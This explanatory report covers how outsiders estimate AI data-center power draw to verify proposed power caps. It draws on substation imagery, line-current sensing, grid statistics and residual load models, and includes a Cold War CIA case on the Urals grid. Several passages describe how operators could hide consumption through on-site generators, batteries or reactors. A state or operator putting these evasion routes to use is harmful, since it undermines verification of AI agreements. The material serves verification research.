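# Estimating Data-Center Power Use from Outside, and How On-Site Generation Undermines Power Caps

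## What has to be measured, and why a power cap would need it

A data center is one or more buildings that house servers and the electrical and cooling equipment they need. The largest data centers for artificial intelligence (AI) use as much electricity as a city. Operators know how much they use from their own meters, but outsiders such as a rival state, a regulator, or a research group have to estimate it from the substations and power lines that feed the site, its cooling equipment, the heat it gives off, and public data about the grid. These estimates matter most to people who want governments to agree on limits for AI. One possible limit is a power cap, an agreed maximum for the electrical power of a data center or of all a country's data centers together. Such a cap is of little use if only the operator can tell whether a site stays under it.

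Some sites also generate their own electricity, so part of their consumption does not appear in grid records. The Colossus data centers that xAI (now SpaceXAI) runs in Memphis, Tennessee, and Southaven, Mississippi, are a large example.

### Why AI computing takes so much power

AI models run on specialized chips that perform enormous numbers of arithmetic operations, each of which uses a little electricity. Training a leading model keeps thousands of these chips busy for months. The usual reference chip is Nvidia's H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) rated at 700 watts. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, uses that chip's rating to estimate the power a cluster draws at the electricity meter. A server with eight H100s also has to power ordinary processors, memory, fans and power conversion, so it is rated at 10.2 kilowatts (kW), or 1.28 kW per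 GPU. Real jobs run at about 80% of that rating, or roughly 1 kW per GPU. Cooling adds 30 to 110%. Parshall assumes 60%, so a cluster of only 16 chips draws about 26 kW at the meter, as much as 20 American households.

The same chain gives several power figures for a cluster of 100,000 H100s. The chips alone have a combined rating of 70 megawatts (MW). The server ratings add up to about 128 MW, which is the basis for the figure of roughly 130 MW in Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). The servers actually use about 100 MW under heavy load, and with Parshall's allowance for cooling, the whole site uses 160 MW. All four figures are correct, but two people who quote them without saying which they mean can differ by more than a factor of two about the same machines.

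Current sites are larger still. A one-gigawatt (1,000 MW) data center uses about as much electricity as a million US homes, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), which describes a public database that the research organization Epoch AI built by measuring cooling equipment in satellite images. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected five US sites to reach or approach that size during 2026. The Electric Power Research Institute estimates that data centers could use 9 to 17% of US electricity by 2030, up from 4 to 5% today, according to E&E News' *What to know about Trump's AI deal*.

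### Power as something outsiders can check

Chips are hard to monitor from a distance because they look like any other computers, and a state can move them or put them in an unremarkable building. Their electricity use and heat are harder to conceal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, therefore proposes in-person inspections of sites that use anomalously high power. According to the draft, electricity data is also less sensitive than most intelligence, so states can share it more readily.

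In arms control, national technical means are the satellites and other sensors of its own that a state uses to check a treaty without entering the other side's territory. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) extends the term to any method that works without the suspected state's approval, including remote sensing, energy monitoring, whistleblowers and customs data.

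They are fairly hopeful about remote sensing. Commercial satellites can resolve details smaller than a meter, so they could pick out specialized cooling units, and infrared images could reveal a site that its owner had hidden from ordinary cameras. Scher and Thiergart also rate satellite methods as highly feasible within a year, but they think visible-light images probably cannot distinguish AI data centers from other data centers, and may not distinguish them well from other industrial buildings. They suggest that infrared images may show a data center in use staying within a narrow range of temperatures all day, because the chips and the cooling never stop. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are less hopeful. They place satellite and aerial images among 15 supplementary mechanisms that they consider either very limited in scope or clearly possible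 to circumvent. In their proposal, the images mostly help to choose which suspect sites to inspect.

The three proposals differ more sharply on energy monitoring. Wasil and colleagues describe a passive form, which uses grid data that a state obtains through espionage, and an active form, which uses devices that measure activity on the grid. They expect a reasonably accurate energy figure to give an approximate count of FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps in a computation), though perhaps only well enough to catch large violations. Their list of evasion techniques includes putting the data center inside a power plant. Scher and Thiergart say an intelligence service should watch off-grid generation too. They note that naval reactors already produce tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity, so a state could probably power a large cluster covertly. They also doubt that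 power use can expose small sites, because a cluster of 5,000 H100s needs about 6 MW and many such clusters can train one model together. This is partly why they favor tracking chips, with the search for data centers as a supplement.

Baker and colleagues would instead put power meters inside declared data centers, on individual servers or on larger units, with inspectors guarding them against tampering. They warn that even these readings can't be converted to computation by a simple rule, because an AI chip may use anywhere from below 1% to around 90% of its theoretical capability, depending on the task, the hardware and the software. This is a serious problem for the conversion that Wasil and colleagues have in mind, but not for a power cap, because a verifier enforcing a limit in megawatts doesn't need to know what the chips computed. However, a fixed cap permits more computing as chips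 become more efficient. Scher and Thiergart cite an improvement in chip performance per watt of about 1.6 times a year, and at that rate the same cap would permit about four times as much computing after three years.

### No power cap in force

No international agreement in force appears to cap data-center power, and neither do any of the eight proposals for AI agreements or ways to verify them that Koopmanschap and Barten compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026). Five include power monitoring, as a clue to where computing takes place. Four set thresholds, all measured in operations, operations per second or number of chips. Scher and Thiergart come closest to a cap when they discuss emergency shutdowns, which amount to a cap of zero megawatts. A verifier could use a data center's power draw, together with knowledge of any on-site generators, or potentially thermal images, to confirm that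 it is off.

Some domestic rules do use megawatt thresholds. In July 2026, New York's governor ordered a pause in certain environmental permits for data-center projects that "consume or can consume" 50 MW or more (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause*, 2026). A month earlier, the state legislature had passed its own moratorium with a threshold of 20 MW of peak demand (Davis Polk, *New York State enacts data center moratorium*, 2026). These thresholds determine which new projects must wait for a permit but do not limit data centers that are already running.

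In March 2026, seven companies including Google, Microsoft and xAI signed a voluntary pledge at the White House to secure their own power sources or expand existing plants, and to pay for grid upgrades (The Decoder, *Tech giants make non-binding White House pledge*). The pledge concerns who pays for the electricity, but it may also put more generators on the data centers' own land, where outsiders will find the power harder to measure.

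### Capacity, draw and energy

New York's phrase "consume or can consume" covers two quantities that an outside observer has to distinguish. *Capacity* is the most power a piece of equipment can carry, generate or remove as heat. *Draw* is the power the site uses at a given moment. Both are measured in megawatts. Capacity changes when somebody installs or removes equipment, while draw changes from second to second.

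*Energy* is draw added up over time, measured in megawatt-hours (MWh). A site that draws a steady 100 MW for a day uses 2,400 MWh. If a utility recorded 2,400 MWh for the day, the average draw was 100 MW, but we can't tell from that total alone whether the site held that level or swung between 50 and 150 MW.

Parshall's server shows the gap between capacity and draw on a small scale. It is rated at 10.2 kW, but one measured server peaked at 8.48 kW during training, and the heaviest jobs in another set of measurements averaged no more than 76% of the rating. Even with an accurate count, an observer who multiplied the number of servers by the rating would overstate the draw by a fifth or more.

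### From IT power to facility power

*Facility power* is all the power the data center uses, including cooling and the losses in transformers and power supplies. *IT power* is the part that reaches the servers and network equipment. Two ratios relate IT power to facility power.

*Power usage effectiveness* (PUE) is average facility energy divided by average IT energy over a period, usually a year. *Peak PUE* is facility power capacity divided by IT power capacity. Peak PUE is normally higher because engineers size the cooling for the hottest day of the year, and it runs below capacity on most days. Epoch AI's rule of thumb that facility power capacity is typically about 1.3 times IT power capacity is a peak PUE.

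Suppose a data center has 100 MW of IT power capacity and a peak PUE of 1.4. Its facility power capacity is

> 100 MW × 1.4 = 140 MW,

of which 40 MW is for cooling and losses. Now suppose that over a year the servers average 80 MW and the PUE for that year is 1.2. The facility then averages 96 MW and uses about 841,000 MWh. Under a cap of 120 MW, this data center would be in violation if the cap applied to capacity, and comfortably within it if the cap applied to average draw. An agreement that only said "120 MW" would leave the two sides to argue about it.

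PUE also causes error when an observer estimates server power from facility capacity. An observer who correctly finds 140 MW of facility capacity but assumes a peak PUE of 1.3 will conclude that the servers can draw 108 MW, which is about 8% too high.

### Two balances

Every estimate from outside rests on one of two pieces of bookkeeping. The first follows the electricity. At any moment,

> facility power = grid import + on-site generation + battery discharge − export − battery charging.

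The utility's meter sits between the grid and the site, so it measures only imports and exports. Electricity made on the customer's side of the meter is called *behind-the-meter generation*, and the meter does not record it. If the 140 MW site above runs at full load and takes 50 MW from its own gas turbines, the meter shows 90 MW, which understates the site's consumption by 36%.

Batteries can also distort the meter reading, by lowering it for an hour or smoothing it from one second to the next. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes storage that charges and discharges in step with the chips, so that the meter records a flat load. Unlike a generator, which can run all year, a battery has to be recharged with the energy it supplied, plus some losses, so it hides almost nothing over a day or a month.

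Parshall applies similar arithmetic to the grid. Downstream meter readings must add up to the upstream reading minus losses, and any further gap points to an undeclared load. The method is sensitive enough to look for clusters of 16 chips, but Parshall explicitly excludes off-grid generation. A cluster that runs entirely on its own generator draws no power from the grid, so it creates no gap between the readings.

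The second balance follows the heat. Computing stores no energy, so nearly all the electricity that enters the servers turns into heat within moments, and so does the electricity that runs the fans and pumps:

> heat leaving the site ≈ facility power.

Koopmanschap and Barten use this equality when they estimate that a facility with the computing performance of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 MW continuously and gives off about 10 MW of heat. The main advantage of measuring heat over reading the grid meter is that it also covers electricity from a turbine behind the building. However, generators that burn fuel on site give off waste heat of their own, which an observer has to separate from the heat produced by the electricity.

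Each remote method sees one term of one balance:

| What an outsider examines | Term it bears on | Capacity or draw |
|---|---|---|
| Substations and power lines in images | Grid import | Capacity |
| Utility records and electricity statistics | Grid import, sometimes net of export | Energy, and so average draw |
| Sensors on the grid | Grid import, less any export | Draw |
| Chillers and cooling towers in images | Heat leaving the site | Capacity |
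| Thermal infrared images | Heat leaving the site | Signs of draw when the image was taken |
| Generators in images and permits | On-site generation | Capacity |
| Generators' fuel use or exhaust | On-site generation | Output over a period, or signs of it at one moment |
| Battery units in images | Battery charging and discharge | Capacity |

The methods are most useful when their results are compared. If a site has cooling for 140 MW and a grid connection that can carry only 90 MW, either the owner has left 50 MW of cooling idle, perhaps for a later expansion, or the site has another source of electricity. Baker and colleagues recommend that even inspectors with meters inside the building look for hidden cables and unmetered backup generators, and compare the metered draw with the cooling equipment, the electrical equipment and the heat output.

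## Reading capacity from substations and transmission lines

A large data center takes power from the grid at high voltage, often 100 kilovolts (kV) or more, and a *substation* steps that voltage down for the site. The substation's transformers and the power lines that feed it must be able to carry the most power the site will import. Most of this equipment stands in the open, so an observer can estimate the capacity of the grid connection from images. It is much harder to find out how much of that capacity the site uses on a given day, and the estimate leaves out any power from the site's own generators.

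### From an image to megawatts

Substations are usually easy to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes a typical American substation as a flat lot of gray concrete with steel frames, metal bars that carry the current, and box-shaped transformers. Analysts can make these out at a resolution of 50 cm or better. A similar yard without transformers is a switchyard, which reroutes power without changing its voltage. Even sites that start on their own generators almost always connect to the grid eventually, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, so there is normally a substation to look for.

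The next step is to count the transformers and estimate how much power each can carry. Manufacturers rate transformers in megavolt-amperes (MVA), a measure of voltage times current. Multiplying the rating by the *power factor*, the fraction of that product that does useful work, gives megawatts. At a power factor of 0.95, a 100 MVA transformer can deliver 95 MW.

Estimating a transformer's rating from the size of its tank is error-prone. If engineers scale a design up evenly, its rating grows with roughly the fourth power of its length, because the cross-section of the iron core and the space for the windings each grow with the square of the length. A transformer with twice the rating is only about 19% longer. In an image with 30 cm pixels, misjudging the length of an 8 m tank by one pixel is an error of 4%, which becomes about 16% in the rating. Cooling adds to the uncertainty, since the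 same transformer might carry 60 MVA without its fans and 100 MVA with all of them running. Observers can estimate more accurately when they can compare a transformer with a similar one whose rating is public.

Each circuit on a transmission line has three sets of conductors, one for each phase of the alternating current, so a tower with six sets carries two circuits. Higher voltages need wider gaps between conductors and longer insulators. A string of standard insulator discs typically has about 8 discs at 115 kV (roughly 1.2 m long), 13 at 230 kV (roughly 1.9 m) and 24 at 500 kV (roughly 3.5 m). Photographs taken from the ground or at an angle show the strings best, because at most towers they hang straight down and are hard to see from overhead. Lines at 500 kV also usually have a bundle of two to four conductors for each phase, while lower-voltage lines often have one. The width of the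 cleared strip is a weaker clue to voltage. In Los Angeles City Planning's *Typical EMF Levels for Transmission Lines*, the strip extends about 15 m to each side for both 115 kV and 230 kV lines, and only 20 m for 500 kV.

Once the observer has a voltage, the power in a three-phase circuit is

> P = √3 × V × I × power factor,

where V is the voltage between two phases and I is the current in each. To carry 1,000 MW at 500 kV and a power factor of 1, a circuit needs

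> I = 1,000 MW ÷ (√3 × 500 kV) ≈ 1,155 amperes (A).

That is slightly more than the load Elon Musk announced in November 2026 for a new 500 kV connection to Colossus 2, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026). At 230 kV, the same 1,000 MW would take about 2,510 A.

Current heats a conductor and makes it sag, which limits how much current it can safely carry. A common type about 28 mm thick can carry around 900 A. With one such conductor per phase, a 161 kV circuit has a thermal limit of about 250 MW, while a 500 kV circuit with three per phase could carry more than 2,300 MW. Grid operators often keep the load on long lines well below the thermal limit to hold the voltage steady. Power passes through the lines and then the transformers, so whichever has less capacity limits the import.

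The observer also has to allow for spare equipment. Utilities and data-center owners normally install enough transformers to keep the site running when one fails. With n equal transformers, the capacity that remains after a failure is

> firm capacity = (n − 1) × rating of one transformer.

Suppose a substation has three 100 MVA transformers. At a power factor of 0.95, its firm capacity, meaning the load it can carry with one transformer out of service, is 190 MW. An observer who added up the ratings would get 285 MW, which is 50% more. The sum would be 100% above firm capacity with two such transformers and 20% above it with six. Counting spare transmission lines overstates firm capacity in the same way.

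The draw is usually even lower, because owners leave a margin for hot days and expansion. A verifier of a power cap may still care about the larger figure, because an owner who accepts the risk of an outage can run all three transformers at once. The site could then import 285 MW if the lines can carry it.

### The Colossus 1 substations

xAI's first Memphis site, Colossus 1, has three substations. In July 2024 the city's utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), marked two of them on a satellite image: an existing 8 MW substation to the northeast and a future 150 MW one to the northwest. An image from October 2025 shows a third to the southeast. It is roughly the same size as the northwestern one, so the Federation of American Scientists infers that it can also provide about 150 MW.

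In May, MLGW (2025) reported that xAI was receiving 8 MW from the old substation and 142 MW from the new one. A second new substation was under construction and would supply another 150 MW if the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal power company that supplies Memphis, approved. Together, the three substations would supply 300 MW, compared with the 308 MW estimated from the marked image and the size comparison.

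The difference is less than 3%, but the test was not blind. The utility had announced the second 150 MW five months before the date of the image. The comparison also relied on a neighboring substation that served the same customer and had a published capacity. Without that figure, the analysts would have had to estimate the transformers' capacity themselves, which is prone to error.

TVA had approved 150 MW for the whole site, and subtracting the old substation's 8 MW leaves 142 MW. The 142 MW figure probably reflects this approval and not a limit of the equipment, in which case no image could have revealed it. The Federation takes the gap between 150 and 142 MW as a sign that exact estimates may not be feasible, but the approval is a simpler explanation.

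The old substation, which had served an Electrolux factory in the same building, could deliver far more power than xAI received from it. MLGW's *xAi Project Quick Facts* describes the utility's plan to raise the substation's capacity to 50 MW by adding several circuit breakers. WREG, a Memphis television station, reported the cost as $760,000. According to Enlit World, an energy trade publication, MLGW carried out the upgrade over the summer. Yet in May 2025 xAI was still receiving only 8 MW from the substation. A few extra breakers are easy to miss in a satellite image, so an observer could have overlooked a sixfold increase in capacity. An observer who noticed the increase and assumed that xAI used all of it would have overstated the supply sixfold.

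Even MLGW's figures show how much power the site could receive, not how much it drew. MLGW's summary describes the site as "energized to receive" 150 MW, and xAI had agreed to use less power from the grid when demand was high.

### Working out the Urals grid from a magazine photograph

The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) faced a harder version of this problem in the 1950s, when it wanted to know how much electricity Soviet atomic plants in the Urals used. A plant's output of fissile material was proportional to its power consumption. In *The Decryption of a Picture*, Henry Lowenhaupt describes how he and his colleague Charles Reeves found out. They were interested in three sites: a uranium enrichment plant at Verkh-Neyvinsk, a plutonium complex at Kyshtym, and an unidentified atomic site near Nizhnyaya Tura.

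The Soviet Union treated the Urals power system as secret and severely restricted travel in the region. In August 1958 Reeves, who had once controlled power flows at Boston Edison, found a photograph of the Sverdlovsk dispatching office in the Soviet magazine *Ogonëk*. A board on the wall appeared to show the region's power plants, substations and transmission lines. Censors had taped over the names and meters, and the photograph cut off part of the board.

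The two men first had to work out what the symbols could mean, especially the dots on the substation panels. If the dots stood for transformers, Reeves could estimate the power flowing through each large substation within narrow limits. If they stood for switches, he would have to calculate it from the number of lines and the output of the power plants connected to them.

Reeves then found a panel with the same arrangement of transmission lines as a diagram of the Kama hydroelectric station in a Soviet trade journal. Soviet publications had also reported that new 220 kV lines ran from Kama to a substation serving Sverdlovsk and met another line from the south. By following these connections, he located two large power plants on the board. Their panels seemed to show 8 and 5 turbogenerators, the same numbers a British delegation had seen on a 1957 visit. He now knew roughly which way the board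 faced and that it mostly showed lines of 110 and 220 kV.

Reeves needed three more months to be sure of the details and another two to work out what they implied. By his own count, he drew on 103 items in the Soviet press and technical literature, about 25 photographs taken in the area, 11 accounts by former prisoners of war and 4 by visiting delegations. Camera balloons that had drifted over the Soviet Union had photographed some of the routes. He judged from the width of one cut through the trees that it probably held two 110 kV lines.

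Some of the best clues were the lengths of transmission lines. A Soviet book on the history of electric power in the Urals gave the length of the first 220 kV line from Nizhnyaya Tura "to Sverdlovsk" as 102 miles. Reeves measured that distance along the railroad and reached Verkh-Neyvinsk instead. A photograph from another balloon then showed that the 220 kV route bypassed the industrial city of Nizhniy Tagil. He concluded that the power plant at Nizhnyaya Tura existed to supply the two atomic sites.

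Reeves concluded that ten lines served Verkh-Neyvinsk, seven at 110 kV and three at 220 kV. Lowenhaupt does not print the calculation of the power flows, but the basic rule is that the power entering each junction must equal the power leaving it. For example, the National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Electric Power in the Ural Region, USSR* (1961), a later US study of aerial and satellite photographs, estimated the capacity of the Nizhnyaya Tura power plant at 550 MW. If the atomic site next to it took 100 MW, the plant could send at most about 450 MW to Verkh-Neyvinsk, and other power plants had to supply the rest.

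In April 1959 Reeves estimated the supply to Verkh-Neyvinsk at 1,000 MW, plus or minus 15%. That was about half of the roughly 2,000 MW drawn by the American enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, according to Lowenhaupt's *Mission to Birch Woods*. Reeves estimated 150 MW for Kyshtym, plus or minus 30%, and up to 100 MW for the site near Nizhnyaya Tura. As a rough check, if all ten lines fed Verkh-Neyvinsk at equal current, 1,000 MW would require about 400 A in each, which is a moderate load.

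Three months later a U-2 spy plane photographed Verkh-Neyvinsk and Nizhnyaya Tura, but clouds covered Kyshtym. The photographs indicated that the Verkh-Neyvinsk estimate was about 10% too high, which would put the actual figure near 910 MW, within Reeves's margin. The dots turned out to be switches, so he had been right to work from the lines and power plants. However, the U-2 figure was also estimated from photographs, and Lowenhaupt reports no check on the Kyshtym figure.

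Reeves also had advantages that an observer of data centers may lack. Enrichment plants of this type ran steadily day and night, and one large power plant served only atomic sites. It is much harder to tell where power goes in a dense urban grid with many customers. The 1961 study found the networks inside three Urals cities too complicated to trace on its regional map. Meanwhile, CIA economists were trying to estimate the same figures by subtracting ordinary consumption from regional generation.

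### Hidden, shared and unused equipment

Some substations are indoors. The Federation of American Scientists mentions compact gas-insulated equipment, noise reduction, and temperature control in hot countries such as the United Arab Emirates as possible reasons. Epoch AI notes that in China a rectangular building often covers the substation, but cables still come out of it. An observer may then be able to count the lines but not the transformers. If the cables are also underground, images taken during construction may show the trench but are unlikely to reveal the number of cables or their voltage.

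A visible substation may also serve other customers. The 1961 study counted seven substations at Verkh-Neyvinsk, six serving the enrichment plant and one serving local industry. The building that xAI bought for Colossus 2, on Tulane Road in Memphis, has a very large substation just to its west. In July, MLGW (2025) was supplying that address with only about 0.5 MW. An observer who attributed the substation's full capacity to the data center would have overestimated the power it drew from the grid by orders of magnitude.

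Utilities often build lines before they need the full capacity. The National Photographic Interpretation Center listed a Urals line designed for 500 kV that reportedly ran at 220 kV. At the same current, it would carry only 44% of the power it could carry at 500 kV. The Shagol substation near Chelyabinsk was only partly in service, and some of its transformers and switching equipment were still missing.

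Analysts can also get the voltage wrong. A month after the 1961 study, the center corrected the label of one line on its map from "400 (500) kV" to "planned 220 kV". For two other lines, the analysts ruled out 220 kV because Soviet circuit diagrams showed no plans for it, so they relied on documents as much as on photographs.

Unused capacity can look the same as capacity that serves a hidden consumer. The same analysts searched for new industry that would explain the large power capacity between Sverdlovsk and Verkhniy-Ufaley, but found none in the cloud-free areas. Near the town of Arti, they saw what were probably two 110 kV lines disappearing under clouds. They knew of no industry there that needed so much power, so they suspected an undisclosed use. In both places the equipment was a reason to look further, but the analysts could not determine from it whether anyone was using the power.

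### Measuring the current in a line

Measuring the current in the lines would show an observer how much of the capacity is in use. Current produces a magnetic field around a line, which sensors can measure without touching it. The formula above then gives the power from the current, the line's voltage and an assumed power factor. The magnetic field alone does not show which way the power flows, which matters at a site that sometimes exports electricity.

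*EPRI's Non-Contact, Portable Polyphase Current Sensor* (Jansen, 2012) describes a field test of this method near Birmingham, Alabama. Engineers placed three pairs of sensing coils on the ground under a 230 kV line about 18 m high. The line carried about 505 A in each phase, or roughly 200 MW at a power factor of 1. Compared with readings from the nearby substation, the errors were 2%, 2% and 6% for the three phases, and 1% for the combined current that matters most for power. A trained person can set up the sensors in less than 30 minutes. Jansen reports only one reading from this line and warns against drawing statistical conclusions from it.

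The test worked partly because the engineers knew the layout of the conductors and could calculate their height. The same field can correspond to very different currents, depending on where the conductors are. *Noncontact Operation-State Monitoring Technology Based on Magnetic-Field Sensing* (Sun, Huang et al., 2013) simulates a 500 kV line carrying 1,000 A. One meter above the ground, the strongest field was 9.5 microtesla when the conductors sagged by 3 m and 17.2 microtesla when they sagged by 10 m. An observer who assumed a 3 m sag when the actual sag was 10 m would overestimate the current by about 80%. The paper proposes using an array of sensors to solve for the conductors' position and the current together.

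Results in a small laboratory setup were less accurate. Chy, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time Load Current Monitoring of Overhead Lines Using GMR Sensors*, placed cheap magnetic sensors below a 400-volt line with a 3 m span. Accuracy ranged from 65% to 91%, depending on the conductor and the type of load. They suggest that small errors in the position and angle of the sensors may account for some of the difference.

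Distance is a serious limitation. The Los Angeles City Planning figures give typical magnetic fields, here in microtesla:

| Line voltage | At the line | 15 m away (20 m for 500 kV) | 30 m | 61 m | 91 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 115 kV | 2.97 | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 230 kV | 5.75 | 1.95 | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| 500 kV | 8.67 | 2.94 | 1.26 | 0.32 | 0.14 |

Between 30 and 91 m, the field falls roughly as the inverse square of distance, because the fields of the three phases largely cancel. If this trend continued, the 500 kV line would produce about one nanotesla (a thousandth of a microtesla) at 1 km. Good sensors can detect that, but they also pick up other magnetic fields nearby. *Sensitive magnetometry in challenging environments* (2020) describes a sensor network in Berkeley, California, that is sensitive enough to detect such a field. The BART railway was the dominant source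 of magnetic noise there.

Repeated magnetic field readings close to a line can reveal changes in its load. PSEG Long Island, a New York utility, published a week of measurements taken every five minutes beneath a 500 kV line. The field varied between 2.2 and 6.3 microtesla, mostly because the current changed, though conductor sag would also have some effect. A verifier could take similar readings outside a data center's fence, but would normally need permission to place sensors within tens of meters of the line.

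Satellites can detect power lines from much farther away, but they do not give a usable current reading for a particular site. *Electromagnetic emissions by ZEVS transmitter and the "Northern transit" power transmission line* reports that the Chinese satellite CSES detected the 50-hertz emission of a long line in northern Russia from an altitude of about 500 km. *CSES Satellite Observations of 50 Hz Power Line Radiation Over Mainland China* reports that the same satellite detected emissions over China less often in February 2020, when the pandemic shut down much of the country's industry. But the detection rate also changed with sunlight and the seasons, since the signals must pass through the ionosphere, the electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere.

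## Using electricity statistics and grid measurements

To measure the current in a line, an observer needs sensors within tens of meters of it. Grid operators already meter the electricity that flows through whole regions, and many publish some of the results, which an observer can use without going near the data center. But a region's *load*, the total power its customers draw from the grid, can come from millions of homes and businesses. Even a very large data center usually accounts for a small share of it, and the published figures rarely name individual customers.

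### What the United States publishes

The main official source is the US Energy Information Administration (EIA). A notice from EIA (2025) lists ten surveys of the power industry, including annual and monthly surveys and a daily one. The daily survey reports hourly load in the area of each balancing authority, the organization that keeps supply and demand equal in one part of the grid. Some balancing authorities are single utilities, while PJM, the largest, serves all or part of 13 states.

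Utilities and grid operators also file hourly loads with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). *The Cheap Hours Don't Stay Cheap* (2026), a study of data centers that move their work to hours of cheap power, uses state loads estimated from these filings together with EIA's hourly figures. The two sets can cover overlapping areas, so an observer who added them would count some load twice.

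Sales figures are published less often but are more detailed, because EIA divides them by type of customer. Commercial sales in Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers, rose by nearly 30 million MWh between 2019 and 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Commercial Electricity Sales Have Soared in Virginia, Driven by Data Centers* (2026). Averaged over the 8,760 hours in a year, that is about 3,400 MW of additional demand. EIA attributes the growth largely to data centers, but also to electric vehicles and to buildings that switched to electric equipment, and the sales figures don't separate these causes.

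Fortune's *Data centers went from about 3% of Oregon’s electricity use* (2026) reports that data centers' share of the state's electricity use rose from about 3% to about 23% in a decade, and that they account for 96% of the growth in power sales since 2020. When one industry is responsible for nearly all the growth, a state total is a fair guide to what that industry uses, though it doesn't show how much each site draws.

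EIA has no regular count of data-center electricity use, so researchers have to model it. For example, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) starts from shipments of computing equipment, then applies models of how much electricity each device and its cooling use.

In November 2026, EIA proposed an annual survey of every US data center with at least 1 MW of IT design capacity, or about 1,400 respondents, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). EIA would publish the results only in aggregate, so an outsider could use them to check a national estimate but not a particular site's consumption. The notice doesn't specify whether companies would have to answer. Kearney reports that EIA halted a 2024 survey of cryptocurrency mines after two mining companies sued.

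Two other measures may produce more detailed data. *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, reports that Congress passed a bill on December 1 requiring EIA to add computing sites to its annual survey of utilities. FERC has also approved a proposal requiring utilities to report customers of 50 MW or more to a large-load register. The usefulness of either measure to an outside observer depends on how much of the data becomes public.

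Grid operators also report how much new load developers have asked to connect, but these figures are poor guides to consumption. In June 2026, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, had requests for 438 GW, almost 90% of it for data centers (Walton, 2026, *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*). By August the estimate was 474 GW, and the governor had called for an audit of all the data centers in the queue (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). The Texas grid's highest load in 2023 was about 85 GW, so developers can't build most of these projects soon.

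ERCOT says its demand forecasts are wrong because of the influx of data centers, according to ABC13 Houston's *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy* (2026). The US Department of Energy wants PJM to be able to track whether each project enters service or is "delayed, reduced, or cancelled" (filing quoted in Howland, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*, 2026). A request for power is still a useful lead because it can reveal a planned site before there is anything to photograph.

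### What China publishes

China's National Energy Administration publishes the country's electricity consumption every month, with separate figures for agriculture, industry, services and households. It put the total for 2025 at about 10.4 trillion kilowatt-hours, an average draw of nearly 1,200 GW. A data center that draws 1 GW all year would account for about 0.08% of that. A 1% error in the national total would equal the consumption of about a dozen such sites.

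The most relevant category covers information transmission, software and information technology services. Its consumption has been growing much faster than total electricity use, but the category also includes telephone networks and ordinary offices. A company that runs its own data center may appear under its main line of business instead.

Provincial totals are more useful. In a province that uses 150 billion kilowatt-hours a year, the same 1 GW site would account for about 6% of consumption. Several of the provinces that the central government has chosen as data-center hubs, such as Ningxia and Gansu, have small populations and modest loads, which makes a large site easier to detect. But they also have energy-intensive industry, and one new aluminum smelter can add as much load as a large data center.

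The biggest difference from the United States is in hourly data. China does not appear to publish a national series of hourly loads by region. Grid companies announce record peaks, and provinces with short-term electricity markets generally share load curves with registered participants. A foreign observer with only public monthly totals can estimate average draw but can't compare quiet nights with hot afternoons, which is one of the better ways to distinguish a data center's load from air conditioning. China also has no public national list of connection requests like the one in Texas, so observers have to identify planned sites from local approvals, company announcements and tenders.

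### The residual method

An observer with regional data can look for a load that nobody has declared by predicting what the region should use without it:

> residual = recorded load − load predicted from weather, the calendar and known industry.

The observer first fits a statistical model to electricity load from before the suspected data center opened, then uses it to predict load for later hours and checks whether the recorded load is persistently higher. *Causal Inference in Energy Demand Prediction* (2025), for example, uses the hour, month, temperature, humidity, wind speed and solar radiation as inputs, along with public load data from a balancing authority in the Upper Great Plains from September 2023 to August 2025. The study uses recorded weather rather than forecasts, so errors in weather forecasts don't affect its results. An observer studying past months can do the same.

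The observer can also include known data centers in the model. *Certificates without Electrons?* (2026) combines hourly temperature and rainfall with a commercial database of data-center locations, opening dates and capacities. But if the observer assumes that a declared 500 MW site runs at 80% of capacity when it actually runs at 60%, the prediction is 100 MW too high, and an undeclared load of 100 MW would not show up in the residual.

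If the region's load averages 30 GW and the hourly prediction errors have a standard deviation of 600 MW, or 2% of the load, a new 300 MW data center shifts the residual by half a standard deviation. In a single hour, this shift can't be distinguished from ordinary prediction error, because errors at least that large in the same direction occur about 31% of the time without the data center.

Averaging helps. If the observer takes one hour from each of 30 days and the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the average is

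> 600 MW ÷ √30 ≈ 110 MW.

The 300 MW load is now 2.7 standard deviations from zero, which is fairly strong evidence if the observer chose the region and month in advance. The evidence is much weaker if the observer searched for anything unusual, because testing 60 regions every month at that threshold would produce about two false alarms a year.

Real errors are not independent, because a model that underestimates the load on one hot day will probably do so again on the next. If each error has a correlation of *r* with the one before, and the correlation fades steadily with time, *n* errors are worth only about

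> n × (1 − r) ÷ (1 + r)

independent ones. With r = 0.5, the 30 days count as 10 and the standard deviation of the average is about 190 MW. The data center is then only 1.6 standard deviations from zero. With r = 0.8, the standard deviation exceeds 300 MW, so the error is as large as the load the observer is looking for.

Some errors don't average out. If households bought heat pumps or electric cars after the observer fitted the model, the load will be higher in every month that follows. If the uncertainty from this kind of error has a standard deviation of 200 MW, even ten years of data can't bring the total uncertainty below 200 MW. The observer would need other information, such as car registrations, to reduce it.

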